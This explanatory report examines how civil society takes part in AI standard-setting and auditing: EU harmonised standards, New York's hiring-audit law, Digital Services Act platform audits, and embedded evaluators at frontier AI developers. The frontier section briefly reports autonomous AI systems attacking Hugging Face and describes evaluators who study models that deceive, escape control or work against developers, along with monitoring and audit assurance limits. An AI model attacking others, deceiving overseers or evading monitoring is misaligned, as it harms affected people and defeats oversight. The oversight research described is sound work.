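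To catch up, CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also cut a stage from the procedure. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. It probably also favoured organisations that could already afford to send people to meetings.

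### Who can take part, and who votes

EU law gives four European organisations a recognised role in standard-setting. The grants in the table are yearly averages and cover the organisations' work on all standards, from toys to machinery.

| Organisation | Represents | EU grant | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
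| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads a task group on inclusiveness |
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Chairs the working group on risk and quality management |

All four can attend meetings, propose wording and file a formal opinion on a draft, but only the national bodies vote. Consumers and workers therefore have no veto like the one each FSC chamber holds. They can still influence the standards, because a working group that seeks consensus has to deal with a persistent objection. Their role is somewhere between being consulted and deciding jointly.

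SBS has the largest grant and arguably the most useful chair, but it represents businesses and so isn't part of civil society as defined here. Other groups take part without recognised status, including the children's rights charity 5Rights and Algorithm Audit, the foundation that examined DUO's risk score. A local claimants' association could try to join its national standards body's committee, where it would compete for attention with companies that have staff for this work.

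The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) that the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry discouraged civil society from taking part. Just over three years passed between the Commission's first request and the publication of EN 18286. A charity that paid someone €400 a day to follow the work one day a week would have spent about €65,000 over that time to have a say in one standard, or perhaps two. The Commission says that EU funding covers most of the four recognised organisations' costs, but acknowledges that they still struggle with the length of the process and a shortage of skills.

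### Two counts of the same committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, looked up 143 members of JTC 21. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9% from civil society. The Commission cites a different count, from a 2025 questionnaire by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

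These counts conflict less than they seem to. If 79 of the 143 members were from companies or consultancies, 64 were not, and counting eight self-employed consultants as "independents" would raise that group to 72, a majority. The questionnaire also covers only the members who answered it, and outsiders can't open the platform that holds the results. The Commission's total doesn't show how many of the experts speak for civil society, so it does little to rebut the complaint that civil society has too few.

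The Commission also defends industry's role, arguing that writing technical requirements takes people who know how companies build these systems, and that companies are the main users of the standards. These are good reasons to include many engineers, but weaker ones for letting them decide how much unfairness is tolerable.

### Minutes that the public cannot read

Outsiders can't easily check who argued for what. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating organisations, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent. The Commission told the Ombudsman that even it could see only which national body had appointed an expert, not who employed the expert.

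CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more to inform the public about AI than was usual for other standards. They pointed to a website, a LinkedIn group, the public enquiry, and a newsletter on inclusiveness that ETUC coordinates and that has about 500 subscribers. These help people follow the work, but readers can't learn from a newsletter whether the expert who weakened a clause works for a company that sells the product.

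Corporate Europe Observatory wants rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, with published affiliations and minutes. The Commission objects that its conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI providers from the committee. This may be true of the rules as a whole, but publishing affiliations would not exclude anybody. The Commission also objects that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

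The law supports the campaigners on public access to finished standards. The EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in 2016, and ruled in 2024 that the public interest in reading them overrides commercial interests. By the Commission's own reasoning, this now applies to EN 18286. The court has not decided whether the public may also see minutes and lists of participants, as Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in April 2026 in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. On 27 November, she called on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

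The act provides another channel, an advisory forum that the Commission must consult when it prepares a request for standards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum's members elected one co-chair from a civil society group and one from an AI company in November 2026. But this was only the forum's second meeting, and the Commission had already issued both requests.

### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

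The act requires providers to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who makes that judgment. Because providers must carry out the risk management, they will normally decide, unless a standard gives someone else a role in the decision.

Suppose a vendor has done what it can to improve its benefits software, but the software still stops payments to 2% of honest claimants. In a city with 10,000 of them, 200 people would go without money until an investigator cleared them. A standard could deal with this in several ways:

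- **"The provider shall set criteria for acceptable risk."** The vendor can choose a limit of 3%, and the software passes.
- **"The provider shall consider the views of affected people when setting criteria."** The vendor holds a meeting, writes down that claimants wanted a limit of 0.5%, and still chooses 3%.
- **"The provider shall agree the criteria with representatives of affected people."** The claimants can refuse, and the vendor has to improve the software or offer them something, such as emergency payments within two days.

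Changing "consider" to "agree" means claimants decide jointly instead of only being consulted. Most readers of a 60-page standard would miss the change, so a charity needs someone in the working group when the experts discuss the wording.

The provider knows the system best, and no single limit would suit both exam marking and border control, so there are respectable arguments for leaving the decision to the provider. Makers of medical devices have long set their own criteria for acceptable risk. But a patient with a pacemaker gets the benefit as well as the risk, whereas the council's software saves the council money by catching fraud while its mistakes harm honest claimants. Because the vendor's customer is the council, it has little reason to give that harm proper weight.

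The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for certifying how organisations manage AI, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which companies usually take to mean uncertainty about their own objectives. A vendor using that definition might rate wrongly stopped payments as a small risk because claimants rarely sue. The standard also asks organisations to assess effects on people and society, but the Commission found "foundational differences" over risk and ruled it unsuitable for the act's requirements on quality management.

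### Which systems need an outside certifier

Most high-risk systems don't need one.

| High-risk system | Who checks it before it goes on sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, benefits, policing, migration and courts | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | An outside body |
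| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often an outside body |

The vendor of benefits software therefore tests its own product, writes the technical file, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which shows that the maker claims the product meets EU rules. This is not certification as defined here, because no separate body confirms the vendor's claim. For biometrics, a provider that follows a standard can avoid an outside assessment, so the standard affects who checks the system as well as what they check.

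National authorities designate the outside assessors, called notified bodies, after checking their competence and independence. The provider hires and pays the notified body, which creates the same conflict of interest as in forestry. The act doesn't require notified bodies to consult affected people. Similarly, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which cover an organisation's management rather than a particular product.

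Civil society has more opportunities after a system goes on sale. Anyone can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which can investigate and order changes. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can get a provider's documents through that authority. A charity could bring the decision letters its clients received to an equality body and ask it to request the technical file.

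### A rights assessment without a duty to consult

The act separately requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a system. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They must then report the results to the market surveillance authority. The postponement also covers this duty, so it starts in December 2027.

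In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that organisations should involve representatives of affected people as far as possible, and give equality bodies, consumer agencies and others six weeks to respond. The final act has no such duty, so a city can comply by filling in the form without speaking to any claimants. The act's introductory text suggests that organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate.

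Amsterdam did much more than this. It presented Smart Check to its Participation Council three times, but still overrode the council's main advice. A duty to consult would not have changed that decision. But with six weeks' notice, a charity would at least learn about the software before it stopped anyone's payments, and would have time to object in public.

### Five DNA audits that met a standard

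People can follow a standard honestly and still miss its purpose. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, published in April 2026, examines how this happened with software that American crime laboratories use on DNA samples. The software estimates how much better the evidence fits if a suspect's DNA is in the sample than if it isn't. A laboratory has to test the software before using it on real cases, and ASB 018, a standard from 2020, is supposed to ensure that those tests show which kinds of sample it can handle.

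The researchers read five test reports from four laboratories, more than 280 pages in all. Every report could pass as compliant, but none restricted the use of the software to particular types of sample.

Much of the problem with ASB 018 was its weak wording. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of misjudging how many people's DNA is in a sample. An analyst has to enter that number and can easily get it wrong. In one New York report, analysts underestimated it for 25 of 40 samples that contained DNA from five people. Two other laboratories tested the software with the true number, which analysts don't know in real cases, so their results probably overstate the software's reliability in practice.

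The standard also didn't require laboratories to decide in advance what counts as failure. In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of people whose DNA was not in the sample (false positives) and missed up to 16% of those whose DNA was (false negatives). The report concludes that the software performed "as expected". Colorado's laboratory found several false negatives and advised its analysts to "exhibit caution".

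Judges in two federal cases relied on these limits, excluding DNA results because the samples fell outside the range a laboratory had tested. If a report sets no range, the defence cannot argue that a sample falls outside it. In another case, the judge counted compliance with ASB 018 in favour of admitting the evidence.

The study has limits. The researchers read the standard as permissively as they could, so a strict assessor might have failed some of the reports. Three of the reports are older than the standard, and only the Maryland report claims to comply with it. Around 100 such reports probably exist, but the public collection the researchers used had only five. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases that involve such software. The study shows what ASB 018 allows but doesn't establish how often laboratories take advantage of it or whether anyone was wrongly imprisoned.

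The process that produced ASB 018 requires openness, balance and a lack of dominance by any one interest, much as campaigners want for JTC 21, but the standard's wording is still vague. The researchers recommend involving people other than the laboratories that use the standard and spelling out who must do what. If ASB 018 had required each laboratory to list the samples on which it would not use the software, all five reports would have failed.

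## Compulsory audits without affected people: New York's hiring law and EU platform rules

The EU AI Act lets most providers check their own systems. New York City's Local Law 144 and the EU's Digital Services Act instead make companies hire an outside auditor every year, but neither gives affected people a formal role in the audit. The New York law, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms.

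An employer covered by the New York law must pay an independent auditor to test its software for bias by sex and race. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### How to calculate an impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the software selects. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to a bank, and the software selects 80 of the men and 68 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 34%, so the impact ratio for women is 34 ÷ 40, or 0.85.

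American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice may be discriminatory. The bank passes this rule of thumb, known as the "four-fifths rule". Local Law 144, the city's audit law, sets no minimum ratio, so the bank would still comply if it published a ratio of 0.4, although it might be breaking anti-discrimination laws.

Some software scores applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may not be the employer's cutoff. If half of the men and half of the women score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for women among those interviewed is 0.25. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

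Missing data can also change the result. Suppose another 60 people applied to the bank without stating their sex. If they were all women and the software rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 68 out of 260, and the ratio would fall from 0.85 to 0.65. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of published audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Under this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8, compared with 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest.

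### What the ratio leaves out

New York's hiring law does not require auditors to check for bias by age, disability or pregnancy. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled a lawsuit over software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An audit that checked only for bias by sex and race could have missed the alleged age cutoffs.

Disability would be hard to add to the calculation. Many applicants prefer not to disclose a disability, and a video interview that is unfair to someone with a stammer may be fine for someone who uses a wheelchair. Each disability group would often be too small to give a reliable ratio. The city already lets auditors leave out racial groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and they have often left out Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants.

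The ratio also doesn't measure whether the software picks people who can do the job. Software that chose applicants at random would tend to get a ratio close to 1. Consumer Reports mentions a journalist who answered an interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for her English.

### How employers decide that the law does not cover them

New York's law applies only to software that replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three situations that qualify: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

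Suppose two hospitals use the same software to choose nurses. The first weights the software's score at 40% and the interview and references at 30% each. The law covers this hospital because the score has the largest weight. The second weights the score and the interview at 50% each. It can consider itself exempt because the score doesn't outweigh the interview, even though the score has more influence there than at the first hospital. Applicants can't see the weights, and they have no formal way to challenge the hospital's decision that it is exempt.

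Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed 46 public comments on the final draft of the city's rules, 13 of them from civil society organisations. These organisations frequently asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audits and notices in autumn 2023 as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found that 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

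These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such software, might use it in an exempt way, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Most employers in their sample hire Cornell graduates, so the sample provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

### Unpublished results and invented applicants

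Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. The true record is probably worse, since auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Declining may be rational for an employer, because a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a more expensive discrimination case.

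Gerchick and colleagues, however, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of a larger collection of 116 audits, published up to November 2024. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, including separate ones for groups such as Black women and Asian men, so a small share of low ratios can be spread across half of the audits.

Some of the published numbers are based on little or no data about the employer's own applicants. Auditors may use test data when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports relied on it. One auditor generated the scores randomly, which tends to make any groups look equal. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same software, so an employer's audit could include hardly any of its own applicants.

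Companies used the results for audit washing despite these weaknesses. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. A dashboard for another tool marked every result green using only test data. The law makes such claims more persuasive, because a company can truthfully say it has had the audit the city requires.

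### What auditors told researchers

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners and experts. Auditors often struggled to get data because the law places duties on the employer, while the software's vendor usually holds the records. Non-disclosure agreements between the two also caused problems. One client had no data on sex and assumed that its applicants were half men and half women, like the American population. Some auditors guessed people's race or sex from their names, which the city's rules forbid.

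Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the law lets auditors decide how to access the software and what evidence to collect. One auditor told Groves and colleagues how easy it would be to pick records that gave "stellar results", but denied doing so. Auditors also disagreed about whether they could advise the companies they audited. Some employers had used another of their own departments as the "independent" auditor.

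### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Staff told one caller to complain to the employer.

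The department had checked 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The comptroller checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including some with auditors' independence and methods.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. (They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and could gain from stricter enforcement.) But the department declined to look for violations before anyone complained, or to find out why so few people did. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is unconvincing because it has barely looked for any.

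This may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the department as having more money and staff and a more aggressive approach under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in early 2026. The department's most useful step on the hiring law would be to demand records of how employers weigh the software's scores.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. It includes safeguards that New York's law lacks. For example, the auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and a platform that doesn't get a positive opinion has a month to set out how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations.

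*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four reports from the first round of audits, published in late 2024. The accountancy firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, while its competitor KPMG audited TikTok. The auditors checked compliance with the same legal duties in very different ways.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
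|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not tell whether the settings had worked throughout the period |
| Protect minors, including from ads based on profiling | Said YouTube identified minors with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on general protections because of a Commission investigation |
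| Don't target ads using sensitive data, such as health | Checked which targeting options advertisers could choose | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility for their data | Tested whether TikTok blocked forbidden keywords |

KPMG reached less favourable conclusions where it admitted the limits of its evidence, while EY gave YouTube a positive conclusion without showing how accurately YouTube identified minors. Auditors who want to please a client could conclude that they should say less about what they failed to check. However, the researchers read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential versions may explain more. Later rounds of audits may also be better.

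### A test with simulated teenagers

Some of the same researchers then tested TikTok themselves. For *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026), they created three pairs of accounts in Germany. One account in each pair belonged to an invented 16- or 17-year-old and the other to an invented adult of 20 or 21. Both had the same interest, which was beauty, fitness or gaming. In December 2025, software ran each account for an hour a day over ten days, watching and liking videos on its topic and skipping the rest. (The researchers argue that the act's rules on researcher access allow this, even if TikTok's terms do not.)

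The accounts were shown 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising of some kind. The act counts a video as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it. That excludes videos by influencers whom a brand pays directly and videos that brands post on their own accounts to promote products.

| | Teenagers' accounts | Adults' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ads that someone paid TikTok to promote | 28 | 515 |
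| Share of these that matched the account's interest | 14% | 21% |
| Other promotion by influencers and brands | 237 | 566 |
| Share of these that matched the account's interest | 92% | 80% |

TikTok appeared to follow the ban on profiled advertising to minors, although 28 ads are too few to be sure. But it showed the teenagers' accounts plenty of promotion that matched their interests, and 223 of the 237 promotional videos were not labelled as advertising.

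Six accounts with one interest each are a crude imitation of real users. The researchers also relied on an AI model to classify the videos, though two people who checked a sample agreed with its choice of advertising type about 90% of the time. The high match rates don't show that TikTok targets promotion separately from other videos. An account that likes only beauty videos will get more beauty videos of every kind, and the promotion may come with them, but a 16-year-old sees personalised advertising either way.

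This promotion falls outside the act's definition, so KPMG did not overlook a violation. An auditor who checks only whether a platform obeys the law will not report harm that the law permits. The researchers were free to ask a broader question, but no teenagers helped them choose it, so the study is better evidence for independent testing than for participation.

### Scope, enforcement or payment?

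Narrow scope is probably the main reason New York has so few published audits. It also explains why the TikTok promotion was outside the official audit. Weak enforcement made this worse in New York because employers had little reason to fear that anyone would question their exemptions. But even a strict inspector could not fine the second hospital for giving the score and the interview equal weight.

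The effect of payment is harder to judge because companies paid the auditors under both laws, so there is no independently paid group for comparison. The evidence is mixed. Half of the published New York audits contain a ratio that could embarrass the client, and KPMG was willing to withhold an opinion from TikTok. But companies can choose auditors whose methods suit them, and several New York employers did not share the results they had paid for.

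None of these explanations accounts for the lack of a pass mark in New York's law. Even if every employer had commissioned an honest, competent audit and posted it, the law would not have required anyone to repair or abandon a biased tool.

### What participation might have changed

Civil society was only consulted on the drafting of New York's rules, and unions and other labour organisations were poorly represented among the commenters. If applicants' representatives had held votes, they might have removed the "substantially assist" test or added age to the audit. The city would still have lacked power over software vendors elsewhere, which is partly why the law puts the burden on employers.

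Affected people could also have improved the audits. The American Civil Liberties Union of Florida recommends that auditors consult the people hiring tools will affect. An applicant with a stammer could show an auditor how voice analysis misjudges her, even if there are too few people like her to calculate a ratio. Parents could have told EY that children lie about their age online. That objection would have been within the audit's scope, because the ban on profiled ads applies when a platform knows with "reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor.

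New York relies on applicants to report violations but gives them little chance of spotting one. Even the trained Cornell students often failed to find an audit or notice after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages. A union or disability charity with the right to demand an employer's records would be much more likely to spot violations. Outsiders have already done some of the city's work without that right, since the department used publications from Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union to identify the 32 companies it reviewed.

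## Outside assessment of the most capable AI models, and civil society's place in it

New York employers and European platforms hire auditors because the law requires it. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, have mostly given outsiders access voluntarily, on terms the companies negotiated themselves. These arrangements grew quickly in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised "employee-like access" for outside evaluators.

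### Evaluators who work inside the company

Outside testers used to get a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such a test also reveals little about what a model does inside the company before release, or whether the company's monitoring covers that activity. The argument is a good one, though Apollo stood to gain from it. Apollo studies whether AI models work against their developers, and it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper.

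Older contracts also gave companies a lot of control over publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes terms that required testers to get written approval before publishing anything. The terms announced in late 2026 are less restrictive, though they vary.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
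| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | A small team for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected safety tests and transcripts |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | One report, without results on models that only OpenAI uses |
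| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within predefined categories, and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |

METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. It will also work at OpenAI, where it plans to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. OpenAI's fourth assessor, Goodfire, is a company whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

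OpenAI's pilots fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to staff and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

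Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer says that a colleague switched off a monitoring system for a weekend, Apollo might establish this from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can tell readers that it declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

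METR and Transluce have a similar right to disclose when restrictions affected their conclusions. This right may be the most valuable term in the agreements, because readers at least learn where evidence is missing.

### What METR found at Anthropic and what it could publish

In a review published in May, before its staff moved in, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and wrote an updated review to match. In the terms used earlier, this was a finding followed by a response, though the response improved Anthropic's argument without making the model safer.

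The embedded team's first results came out on 5 November. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic set as an early warning.

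Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind the acceleration estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In the spring, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had covered four companies and stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The two reports address different questions, so the comparison is rough, but deeper access may give evaluators more evidence that they cannot share.

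A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full version. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

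Byrne has the better argument. The risk that competitors will read a secret is a good reason not to publish it, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that offers to keep it confidential. Anthropic could also let members read the report in a secure room without giving them a copy.

### Independent of whom, and on whose behalf?

When the evidence is secret, readers have to rely on the evaluator's competence and independence. METR gets most of its funding from donations and turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it makes significant use of their models for free. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. Apollo offers monitoring software, so a developer could be both its customer and the subject of its report.

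*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The article also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

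The lack of authority is the most serious of these problems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners who work inside banks. A bank, however, cannot dismiss its examiners. METR can manage without Anthropic's money, but it cannot assess Anthropic's internal research without Anthropic's permission. Its published criticisms suggest that this dependence has not made it timid so far. An earlier METR statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

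These evaluators also don't represent the public, and they don't claim to. They are experts who mostly study whether models deceive people, escape control or speed up their own development. They are unelected and have no members among the people the models affect. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks evaluators for expertise and independence, which are sensible requirements for this work. But a mother whose son confides in a chatbot every night has no say in what they examine, which puts her below consultation on the levels of participation used earlier.

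Anthropic's early talks with Hugging Face about evaluation work are a partial exception. Hugging Face has been the target of an AI attack, so it knows something that an evaluator inside a developer might not. But it is also a technology company with its own commercial interests.

### How much an audit can prove

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance so that readers can tell a quick check from a deep one. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about the properties of one system. The paper describes AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice at the start of 2026 and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. For the most advanced developers, it recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal. AAL-2 requires more internal information, less reliance on the company's word, and an assessment of the whole company.

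AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them in some important way. Goyal and colleagues' simulated auditors had the same problem with false answers.

METR's access at Anthropic probably comes close to AAL-2, but its November report covers only one kind of risk. The OpenAI pilots look more like an ambitious AAL-1. A company could advertise either as an "independent audit", so publishing the assurance level would make audit washing a little harder.

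The paper proposes that audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. Most of the embedded work concerns unintended behaviour, but users and their families can contribute most on social effects, and they don't need access to confidential information to do so. For example, a support group for bereaved parents could tell an auditor which conversations to reconstruct.

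*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" whose standards a government would approve. Under its proposals, however, the public would mostly read summaries, while boards, executives and some regulators would see full reports. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who know the work well but could benefit from greater demand for it.

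### State laws and a White House accord

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that if governments set up outside assessment badly, it could miss the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. It gives New York's hiring law as an example of a law whose scope is too narrow to change much.

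The new measures leave many of these choices open:

- **Illinois:** SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent outside audit every year from 2028. The developer has to arrange the audit, so it will presumably choose and pay the auditor, as companies do in New York and under the Digital Services Act. The law sets rules on publishing the results, which gives the public something to read but no apparent role in the audit.
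- **California:** SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Neither law seems designed to settle who picks and pays the auditor, but campaigners could seek seats in the working groups.
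- **Virginia:** HB 797 tells a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license verification organisations. Legislators may consider a bill in early 2027, so who qualifies, who pays and whether the public gets a say are all undecided.
- **The White House accord:** In September 2026, AI companies pledged to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Each company can choose its own. The accord requires an independent board committee to oversee the findings, but a company's board represents the company.

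California's register could hinder audits by drivers and campaign groups. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the ban on unregistered auditors as covering any "person or company". If the state reads "audit" broadly, a tenants' association that tested a landlord's screening software might need to register first. The state could avoid this by applying the ban only to audits that a law requires or a company commissions.

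A licence could otherwise be useful, because it is a form of accreditation. The state could refuse one to a verification organisation that also advises its clients on how to pass, and withdraw it from one that approves everything. It could also require these organisations to hear from affected people, which would cost little compared with the technical work.

The accord contains no such checks. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company or what independence means, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different levels of rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does lack both definitions.

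Civil society has had more influence over these laws than it will have over the audits. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, commented on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified on the California bills. Such influence is useful, but it largely ends when the law passes, unless the law gives somebody outside the company a continuing role.

### Two scorecards that need no permission

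Outsiders can also grade developers from public information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities run, scores a company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses, with one point for each "yes". The questions cover where the training data came from, how much computing power the company used, and how it tests for risks, among other topics.

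| Edition | Developers | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 40 | 95 | 14 |

In 2024, the researchers kept the same questions but asked developers to submit reports. Many developers disclosed new information in the process, which improved transparency, but those that refused to take part were no longer counted in the average.

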